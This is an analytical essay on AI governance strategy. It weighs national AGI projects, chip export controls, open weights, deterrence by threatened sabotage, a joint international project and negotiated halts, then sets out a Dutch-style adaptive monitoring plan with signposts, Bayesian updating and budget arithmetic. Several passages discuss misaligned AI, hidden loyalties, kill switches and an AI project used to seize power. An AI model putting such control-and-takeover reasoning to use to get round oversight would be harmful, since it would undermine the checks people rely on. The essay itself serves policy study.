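A planner who has no idea which outcome is better can still calculate the 4-point benefit. To cancel it, a unipolar outcome would have to be 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 points worse than a multipolar one. Anyone who doubts that the gap is that large can support the measure without settling which outcome is better. But if the same measure raised the chance of a unipolar outcome from 40 to 80 per cent, a gap of only 13 points would cancel its benefits. The more a measure shifts the odds, the harder it is to judge without a view on which outcome is better.

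Some measures change who would dominate without changing the chance that anyone does. If chip controls raised the chance of American dominance from 15 to 25 per cent and lowered the chance of Chinese dominance from 15 to 5 per cent, the chance of a unipolar outcome would still be 30 per cent. The change would count as a gain or loss within the unipolar scenario.

### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would bring such a large military advantage that the United States must build it first and keep the core infrastructure under American control. Some who share this view hope that a coalition of democracies would use its lead to press other countries into a non-proliferation regime rather than attack them. These supporters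 see racing as necessary because they expect somebody to win, but as Amadori and colleagues point out, they generally don't claim to know that the coalition would, and they treat China as a serious contender.

Barnett and Scher list seven things such a project would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware or software limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each, it would have a 21 per cent chance of succeeding at all seven. The chances are probably linked, since a competent government would do better at most of these tasks. Some failures would also only lead to a multipolar world.

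Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it would also end the benefits of their rivalry, such as scrutinising one another's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. The effect of a merger on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and give the project time to pause at a dangerous moment, but China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan. If pooling added five months to a seven-month lead and China's response took away six, the lead would shrink to six months. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

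Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose hidden loyalties in its AI, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. The government could order it to sell access and accept outside checks. But a monopoly would sell only because of that policy, which is easier to reverse than competing companies' need to sell to survive.

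A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security, but it would also be a more tempting target. It might therefore be better than several companies at keeping out criminals but no safer from China.

Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very unsure. Its conclusion rests partly on its estimate that the risk from misalignment is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others' estimates. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they also oppose a merged project. People with different views of alignment can therefore oppose such a project, but which alternative they favour depends on those views.

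Forethought doubts that a merger is inevitable, which is the strongest argument for shaping one early. Rising costs push towards fewer projects but not necessarily one, because two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of developing AGI. Governments can also get what they need through defence contracts, as they do with other technologies. To stop a leading company from gaining a decisive advantage, a government could require it to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would cap the gap in effective computing power, but the lead in months would depend on the pace of progress. A tenfold gap would be a lead of about 13 months if effective computing power doubled every four months, and just over three months if it doubled every month.

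In 2026 the American debate has mostly been about ownership. Lichtenberg noted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that President Trump's interest in taking stakes in AI companies put him on the same side as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In October, Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that private owners shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every technological revolution brings similar calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons thinks analogies with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray.

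Full nationalisation, unlike a small shareholding, would reduce the number of poles even if the companies kept separate laboratories.

### Export controls on chips

Chip controls limit how much computing power a rival can buy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, linked them directly to polarity in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, at least for a time. If AI then helped to build better AI, that lead might become lasting.

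The US rule of 16 November targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad because they can't buy them. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than 1/2,000 of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

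The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, but a company could still stay under the limit by renting several small, unconnected clusters. These would be enough to serve customers but not to train a frontier model. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorisation if their owner starts serving Chinese customers. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and the public can comment until January.

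African Futures and Innovation argues the opposite, that governing AI probably requires rough parity between the United States and China. Its evidence is that nuclear weapons were used only while one country had them, and that the superpowers negotiated controls once each could destroy the other. But deterrence doesn't require equal strength. In 1961, a year before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States had ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, yet fear of retaliation still restrained it. If AI is similar, restrictions on China that leave it weaker may not prevent an agreement, but they probably would if they threatened its ability to retaliate.

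A longer lead can also make the leader safer. A country seven months ahead could spend three months testing its systems and still be ahead, which a country with a two-month lead couldn't do. The case for controls therefore depends partly on whether the leader would use the time that way. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less leverage the controls provide.

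### Publishing model weights

Open release works against dominance, since anyone with enough chips can run a published model without developing a comparable one. But it limits the leader's advantage only if the published models are close to the best, because a laboratory that publishes last year's model and keeps this year's to itself still has a one-year lead.

African Futures and Innovation accepts that open models promote transparency, innovation and wider access, but it wants developers to stop publishing frontier ones. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can shut it off as the owner of a closed model could. Barnett and Scher have a similar worry about biological weapons. If each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year, the chance of a disaster that year is about 0.05 per cent with five holders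 and 63 per cent with 10,000.

Closed models can raise the same trade-off between safety and competition. According to African Futures and Innovation, the US government blocked exports of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, then lifted the block because it feared losing its narrow lead over China.

Open release therefore reduces the risk of dominance but increases the risk of misuse. Forethought's rule on sharing weights could reduce the first risk without increasing the second as much, because the leader would sell slightly older models to a few competing developers instead of publishing them. The buyers would need good security, and a government would have to decide who qualified. If only American companies qualified, the rule would keep any one of them from dominating the others but would not help balance power between states.

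### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to keep states evenly matched in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a rival's AI project threatened a great power's survival, that power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". To make it stable, states would tell one another in advance how they would respond to such a project, and would keep their own AI projects vulnerable enough for the threats to be credible. States might later replace the threats with off-switches under joint control.

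Deterrence fails if a state notices a bid for dominance too late, so it requires that

time to notice + time to act < time the rival needs to finish.

If a bid for dominance takes six months, a state that needs four months to notice it and three to respond is a month late. Governments have been much slower than that. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* points out that two years passed between a defector's revelations about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and foreign inspections. In one of the paper's scenarios, rivals discover a secret project but accept token concessions and hold back from serious sabotage, and the project uses the extra months to win.

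Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and disrupt frontier projects for now, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They think this could change. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. Developers may also learn to spread training across several sites. A state that can't tell an ordinary data centre from a bid for dominance might attack the wrong one, or wait too long.

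Deterrence also wouldn't stop states from competing over how they use AI. Two countries with equally capable systems could still diverge in power if one let AI run its factories and army while the other kept people in charge of both. The people who control an AI project could still use it to seize power at home. In November the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, a much smaller step than telling each other what would trigger an attack.

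### A joint international project

Several governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed plan on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and contract the project's work out to existing companies. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the equity, cheap access to the AI and commitments to respect their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. China could join but wouldn't be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States wouldn't accept that.

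The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders' agreement may matter more than the two-thirds vote. Private companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of equity set aside for later members, but they would have no votes. If they bought all of it and only the remaining equity counted, the American share of the votes would rise to 52 ÷ 77, or 68 per cent. The United States could then reach two-thirds alone, and the founders' separate vote would be the only check.

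The project would also have physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Such checks can also cause stoppages. If any founder could halt the project alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake in a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be 37 per cent.

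Compared with an American project, this plan would make dictatorship less likely and might create a larger lead, but it would add bureaucracy and make secrets harder to keep. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but concentrate power. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and have a better chance of including China, but Forethought considers it less feasible, partly because the Security Council could block it.

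The plan would make a unipolar outcome more likely, because it aims to give one coalition at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, but its supporters are betting that it would also make such an outcome much better. The plan responds to the worry in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The draft treaty therefore covers only an interim period, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

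The plan's weakness is that China, if it stayed out, might see little difference between an American project and an American-led coalition, and might speed up its own AI development or threaten sabotage either way. No government has adopted the plan, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work behind it as research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue.

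### A negotiated halt or limit

A halt would postpone both outcomes, so the formula needs a third possibility with its own probability and value. That value depends mainly on how the world would use the time and who would be ahead when development resumed. Barnett and Scher favour building the ability to halt now, even before governments agree that they need a halt, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats. They admit that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. It could take decades of research before anyone could justify resuming.

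Falling chip requirements would make a long halt harder to enforce and would also weaken deterrence. If developers kept accumulating chips during the halt, progress could be very fast when it ended, and the state with the most chips would have a large advantage. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how development would resume as well as on the halt itself.

Public support for a halt grew in 2026. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which most American respondents favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. It also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter urging the industry to slow down. But Townhall opposes a full halt because it wants the United States to keep pace with China. It proposes that companies use at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serve users,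 up from an estimated share of less than 40 per cent now.

That limit would cut the share of computing power left for training and research from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. But if companies doubled their total computing power in the meantime, they would still have about five-sixths as much for training and research as before. The limit would also apply only to American developers, so it could narrow their lead without slowing anyone else.

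Two smaller agreements might be easier to reach. The Forethought series includes a convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, while governments drafted treaties. A country with a seven-month lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but a month is very little time to draft such treaties, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. The series also suggests limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research and development, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies might accept this more readily because they could keep selling improved products. This approach would work only if developers could improve the useful capabilities without also improving the dangerous ones, which nobody has shown to be possible.

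### Which approach suits which conditions

Governance researchers often group these measures into three strategies. Cooperative development relies on regulation, defensive technology and international agreements among several developers. Strategic advantage means winning the race, usually through a national project. A global moratorium stops development beyond some threshold. The first two correspond roughly to aiming for a multipolar and a unipolar outcome, respectively.

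Whether cooperative development, strategic advantage or a moratorium is best depends partly on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Cooperative development is most attractive when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. If transformative AI is more than about 20 years away, cooperative development may be best even if alignment is hard, because researchers could find safer ways to build AI and governments could learn to work together. On very short timelines it fails because the pressure to race is too strong. Strategic advantage looks better if transformative AI is a few years away and alignment is moderately hard, since a tightly run project might take more care than competing companies would. If alignment is close to impossible, it makes no difference who wins, and a moratorium is the only reasonable choice unless there is a lot of time. A moratorium may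 also be best if AI arrives too suddenly for the world to adapt, even if alignment is easy, because people could still misuse AI.

This comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the planner starts with no preference between them. Both assumptions favour the moratorium, which is the hardest to achieve. Suppose a successful moratorium is worth 90, a failed attempt 30 and cooperative development 50. Attempting the moratorium is then better than cooperative development only if its chance of success is more than one-third. A failed attempt could be worse than none, because the developers who complied would probably be the careful ones.

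Barnett and Scher separately rate their scenarios on several dangers. Their ratings for misuse, war and lock-in show that the alternatives to a halt trade one danger for another.

| Scenario | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Low | High | Medium |

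A planner who mostly fears terrorists could accept any scenario in the table except Light-Touch, while one who mostly fears a great-power war should reject both the national project and the threat of sabotage. The halt rates at least as well as every other scenario on all three dangers, but the ratings cover only how safe each scenario would be if it came about and leave out how likely anyone is to bring it about.

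### When measures work against each other

According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a bid for dominance needs secrecy, speed, heavy military research and a hawkish foreign policy. A balance between powers needs the opposite, including transparency, verification, multinational agreements and trust. The earlier argument for dividing effort, based on diminishing returns, assumed that work on one scenario doesn't harm work on the other. That assumption is reasonable for research on two different problems, but not for these measures, which work against each other.

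A government that spends equally on unipolar and multipolar scenarios can undermine its efforts in both. Suppose it runs a secret crash programme that has a 40 per cent chance of achieving dominance if rivals don't discover it, and a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. The programme then has a 32 per cent chance of success. If the government also signs a treaty whose inspections raise the chance of discovery to 70 per cent, the programme's chance of success falls to 12 per cent. The treaty has at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, because rivals would leave as soon as they discovered the programme. Without the programme, the treaty might last.

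Secrecy has drawbacks within the unipolar scenario too. Keeping a project secret is easier for governments willing to restrict their employees' movements and communications around the clock, so a secret race favours the states that care least about personal freedom. A freer state could keep the secret by telling very few people, but then only those few could stop a coup.

Some of these measures can be combined. A country can limit chip exports while negotiating a treaty, and could offer to ease the limits in return for inspections. Two measures conflict when one depends on rivals knowing something that the other depends on hiding. Securing model weights can be compatible with inspections, because inspectors can verify how much computing power a laboratory uses without seeing the weights, but hiding a data centre would prevent them from verifying the computing power used there.

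### Moves that nobody can undo

A planner who is unsure which outcome is better has a good reason to avoid forcing either one. Suppose a multipolar outcome is worth 50, and a unipolar one is equally likely to be worth 20 or 80. Committing to a unipolar outcome now is worth 50 on average, the same as a multipolar one. If the planner could learn the unipolar outcome's true value before choosing, the average would rise to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65, so keeping the choice open is worth 15.

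This benefit disappears if somebody else can make the choice first. If a hostile power has a 40 per cent chance of achieving dominance during the wait, and that outcome is worth only 10, waiting is worth 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 10 = 43, which is less than acting at once. Supporters of a national project believe they are in this position. Their opponents think the project would make rivals race harder, and so would cause part of the 40 per cent risk used to justify it.

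Most of the measures have a part that governments can reverse and a part that they can't.

| Measure | Easier to reverse | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| National project | Ownership and contracts, before it becomes dominant | A rival's crash programme in response |
| Export controls | Licence rules | A rival's new chip industry |
| Open release | Permission for future releases | Models that people have already downloaded |
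| Threatened sabotage | The threat itself | A war that follows an attack |
| Joint project | Interim voting rules | A monopoly that no longer needs its members |
| Halt | The ban on training | Time and influence that careful developers lose to those who cheat |

Under an even-handed strategy, governments choose the reversible version of each measure. They can test whether a model would help terrorists before its developer publishes the weights, because they can't recall the weights afterwards. They can announce export limits with a review date and say what a rival could do to have them lifted. They can also design a national project, including its command structure and outside checks, without merging any companies yet. The preparation would be useful if a crisis forced a merger, although having a detailed plan ready might make a merger more tempting.

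An even-handed strategy also pairs each measure with a safeguard against the failure it makes more likely. Forethought gives two examples. A single central project could be restricted to basic training and safety tests, and required to share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. This would limit the project's power. If there were several projects instead, each could be required to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model, which would limit racing between them. Both safeguards also make the two outcomes more alike, so being wrong about which is better would do less harm.

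Forethought thinks getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several. Suppose a good version of either is worth 80, a bad one is worth 20, and the two are equally likely. Making a single project 20 percentage points more likely would then leave the expected value unchanged, while making a good version 10 points more likely would raise it by 6. But the good versions of both arrangements depend heavily on the US government doing its job well, so preparing for both doesn't protect against an incompetent or corrupt US government. Other countries' kill switches, chip supplies and inspectors would provide some protection if their governments secured them early enough.

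## When to revise the weights

A planner who starts from an even split should decide in advance what would justify changing it. Dutch water managers have a similar problem, because they must protect a low-lying country for the next hundred years without knowing how fast the sea will rise. They do only what is needed now, keep later options open and agree on which changes would trigger the next step.

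### Planning to change course

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned this approach into a ten-step method. Planners define success in measurable terms, list possible actions and estimate when each would stop meeting the targets. They then map the sequences of actions that could follow, as a metro map shows several routes to one station, and pick a few they prefer. Finally, they choose signposts (facts to track) and triggers (values of those facts that set off an agreed action).

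Haasnoot and colleagues tested their approach on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the Netherlands' fresh water. The existing plan looked likely to last about 30 years. The country might eventually need to store far more water by raising the lake, but not before about 2080, so they suggested building regulations that would keep this option open. In AI governance, drafting a charter for a national project or funding research on verification chips could also keep options open.

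Most actions take time to prepare, so planners have to decide before the current plan fails:

latest decision date = date the plan fails − time needed to prepare the next action.

If states will need to verify a treaty by 2032 and suitable chips take four years to design and install, governments have to order the chips by 2028, even if nobody is negotiating a treaty yet.

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, argue that a good signal is measurable, reliable, early enough to act on and convincing to the people who would act on it. They distinguish weak signals from strong ones. When the Dutch programme saw signals that the sea might rise faster than expected, it paid for more research but didn't yet change the plan. An AI planner could likewise investigate after a weak signal and move money only after a strong one.

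*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests using the Dutch method for AI, but planners would have to find their own signs. *Artificial Canaries* describes one way to find them, in which experts draw a graph of how milestones lead to one another. Its examples cover harm to political systems from language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence, but not who ends up in control. *The AI Power Disparity Index* notes that nobody has yet built a combined index of shifts in power between AI actors.

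### Six signs to watch

A widening gap between the leader and the runner-up makes a unipolar outcome more likely. Analysts can measure past gaps by recording how long the runner-up took to match the leader's score, but they don't know how long a current lead will last. If a company pulled ahead in January and nobody has caught up by March, they know only that its lead is at least two months. A lead of a given number of months also matters more when progress is faster, so the threshold for revising the weights should be set in doublings of capability rather than in months. Even a narrow gap may not mean that power will stay dispersed. *Extreme power concentration* argues that automation shifts power towards whoever controls AI labour, even in a multipolar world.

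A growing gap between a company's internal and released models also suggests a unipolar outcome, if rivals aren't holding back as much. Auditors inside the laboratories could record when each company first had a capability and when it released that capability. But the gap also grows when a company withholds a new model because it did badly on alignment tests. In that case, the wider gap doesn't show that the company has pulled further ahead of its rivals.

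The third sign is a jump in one company's share of computing power, which analysts can estimate from chip sales, company accounts and electricity use. If the estimates could be wrong by five percentage points, a rise from 28 to 33 per cent may be measurement error. Companies also announce data centres years before opening them. A company that doubles its users may need most of its new chips to serve them, so its share could rise a lot while its research capacity hardly changed.

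A state takeover or a merger of laboratories is easier to see, because it usually requires a law, an order or a share purchase. Either one reduces the number of poles within a country, but if the United States and China both merge their laboratories, the world still has two poles. Ownership is also a poor guide to control. In the Intelligence Rising games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American companies in partnerships with the state often kept final authority over deployment, while Chinese companies tended to act in unison with their government even without a formal takeover.

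Disputes between companies and governments may reveal more about who is in control. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot. An open dispute suggests that the company can still refuse the government's requests. If it gave up the right to refuse, the company and the government would be much closer to a single actor.

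A multipolar outcome becomes more likely when followers copy the leader faster. Analysts can measure how long rivals and open-weight developers take to match each new capability, but followers may match the leader on public tests and still do worse on harder work. Theft can also close the gap unnoticed. In the games, players who hadn't secured their systems often learned of thefts only near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not measure how accurately players judged a rival's lead, and they had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Still, the pattern suggests leaders may overestimate how far ahead they are.

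A verified agreement between states is also evidence for a multipolar outcome. If its members can't leave, however, they are becoming one actor. Planners should count completed inspections rather than signatures. Few of the games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team with substantial AI resources usually tried to break it.

### Setting thresholds in advance

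Planners should set thresholds for revising the weights before evidence appears, because evidence for an outcome that seems far-fetched is easy to explain away. Players in the games often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this resistance might be realistic, or might be a failure of imagination, given that the East India Company was dominant in the 1700s.

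The thresholds below are only illustrations. A real planner would adjust them to the pace of progress and the quality of the data.

| Sign | Points towards | Example threshold | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's gap | Unipolar | Two doublings of capability, lasting six months | Move funds to the leader's charter and safeguards against insiders |
| Internal models ahead of released ones | Unipolar | Six months more than at any rival | Press for audits of internal models |
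| One company's computing share | Unipolar | Half the total of the five largest developers | Propose that the leader sell its older models' weights to rivals |
| State takeover or merger | Unipolar, unless rival states do the same | A government gains the final say over deployment | Publish the draft charter and seek conditions from chip-supplying countries |
| Copying speed | Multipolar | Rivals match new capabilities within two months for a year | Move funds to cyber defence and incident channels |
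| Verified agreement | Multipolar, if members can leave | One full round of inspections in each country | Pay for more inspectors and monitoring tools |

Changing a plan too early wastes money and changing it too late allows avoidable damage, so *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends testing a monitoring system before relying on it. One way to do this is to apply its thresholds to past events. A rule that treated any six-month lead as a strong sign of a unipolar outcome would have produced a false alarm in September 2023, six months after the release of GPT-4, because Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 within the next six months. A longer threshold would have avoided that false alarm, but it would also delay the warning of a lasting lead.

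Signs close to the cause of a change usually give earlier warning. The Dutch programme tracks the global sea level as well as the level on its own coast, because the global figure varies less from year to year, so a trend shows sooner. For AI, chip orders should give earlier warning than shares of computing power. But no choice of signs guarantees a warning. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* notes that abrupt changes are less likely to give warning signs, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers should expect AI systems to change suddenly, and those changes to spread quickly to whatever is connected to them.

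Somebody also has to watch the signs. The Dutch programme gave this job to a standing group of ten experts, although some of the people it consulted thought the existing six-yearly reviews were enough. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 18 times between such reviews. Nobody who would gain from a change in the budget should do this job, since the head of a unipolar programme, for example, has an obvious reason to predict that one actor will dominate.

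### From a sign to a new weight

Planners can update the odds of a unipolar outcome with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign before a unipolar outcome ÷ chance of the sign before a multipolar one).

Suppose a sign appears before 60 per cent of unipolar outcomes and 20 per cent of multipolar ones. It is three times as likely before a unipolar outcome, so seeing it raises the odds of a unipolar outcome from even to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. If the sign fails to appear in the expected period, the probability falls from 50 to 33 per cent, because the sign is absent before 40 per cent of unipolar outcomes and 80 per cent of multipolar ones.

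A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 75 to 90 per cent. But a merger of two laboratories could both widen the leader's gap and increase its computing share. A planner who treated these as three independent signs would reach 96 per cent from one event. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* recommends that a set of signs be both complete and parsimonious, and parsimony helps prevent this double counting.

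The factor of three is a judgement, because there are no past transitions to transformative AI from which to estimate it. If the sign were only one and a half times as likely before a unipolar outcome as before a multipolar one, the probability would rise to 60 per cent. With a factor of three, a planner who started with a range of 20 to 70 per cent would move to about 43 to 88 per cent, a range that still includes even odds.

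A higher probability doesn't always mean a higher weight, because the evidence that raises the probability may also show that governance has less influence. Suppose the leader has pulled so far ahead that the odds of a unipolar outcome have tripled. But the leader now hardly needs outside chips or public consent, so governance work on that outcome can achieve only a third of what it could before. The two changes cancel out, so if the weights were equal before, they are still equal.

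### When a change is worth its cost

Small changes in the weights rarely justify moving staff and money. Under the logarithmic returns described earlier, an even split wastes about 2 per cent of the budget if the true weights are 60/40 and about 18 per cent if they are 80/20. The table applies this to a programme with £10 million a year, assuming that moving each 10 percentage points of the budget costs £1 million in retraining, recruitment and abandoned projects.

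| True weights | Yearly waste from an even split | Cost of moving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | £0.2 million | £1 million | 5 years |
| 75/25 | £1.2 million | £2.5 million | 2 years |
| 80/20 | £1.8 million | £3 million | 1.7 years |

If transformative AI were three years away, the move to 60/40 would never pay for itself. Even with true weights of 80/20, the planner might stop at 70/30. That would cost £2 million and cut the yearly waste to about £0.3 million, while moving the last 10 points would take about four years to pay for itself. Allocating new money costs less than moving existing staff. If the budget grew to £12.5 million and all the growth went to one scenario, the split would move from 50/50 to 60/40 without anyone changing jobs.

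Acting on a false alarm can cost more than a short delay. Suppose a sign points to weights of 80/20, and another year of evidence would show whether it was genuine. If it is genuine, waiting costs the £1.8 million wasted that year. If it is a false alarm and the true weights are still even, moving at once costs £8 million: £3 million for the move, £2 million wasted on the wrong split and £3 million to move back. If the only options are to move fully now or wait a year, the planner should move now only if the sign is more than about 82 per cent likely to be genuine.

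### Work that cannot wait

This calculation assumes the work will be just as useful next year. That may be false for work on a unipolar outcome, because the clearest sign of dominance may appear only once the dominant actor no longer needs to listen to anyone.

Suppose a planner has the same budget in each of two years and gives a unipolar outcome a weight of 30 per cent. Work on the leader's charter is useful only in the first year, while work on a multipolar outcome is equally useful in both. With logarithmic returns, the planner should still spend 30 per cent of the two-year total on the charter. All of that has to be spent in the first year, so it takes up 60 per cent of that year's budget. The rest of the money, over both years, should go to multipolar work.

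Multipolar work can have early deadlines too. If takeoff is fast, for example, states may have to agree on inspections before it begins. If both kinds of work are useful only in the first year, that year's split goes back to 30/70. So the planner has to estimate when each opportunity closes as well as how likely each scenario is.

Early work is also safer if it doesn't commit anyone to one outcome, as with drafting a charter or developing inspection tools. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and preserve as many long-term options as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

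Early work can also lose its funding before it is finished. In some of the Intelligence Rising games, governments took strong action on AI safety in the early turns and then moved on to other goals. A funder who starts work on a charter before the danger is obvious should therefore commit enough money up front to finish it.
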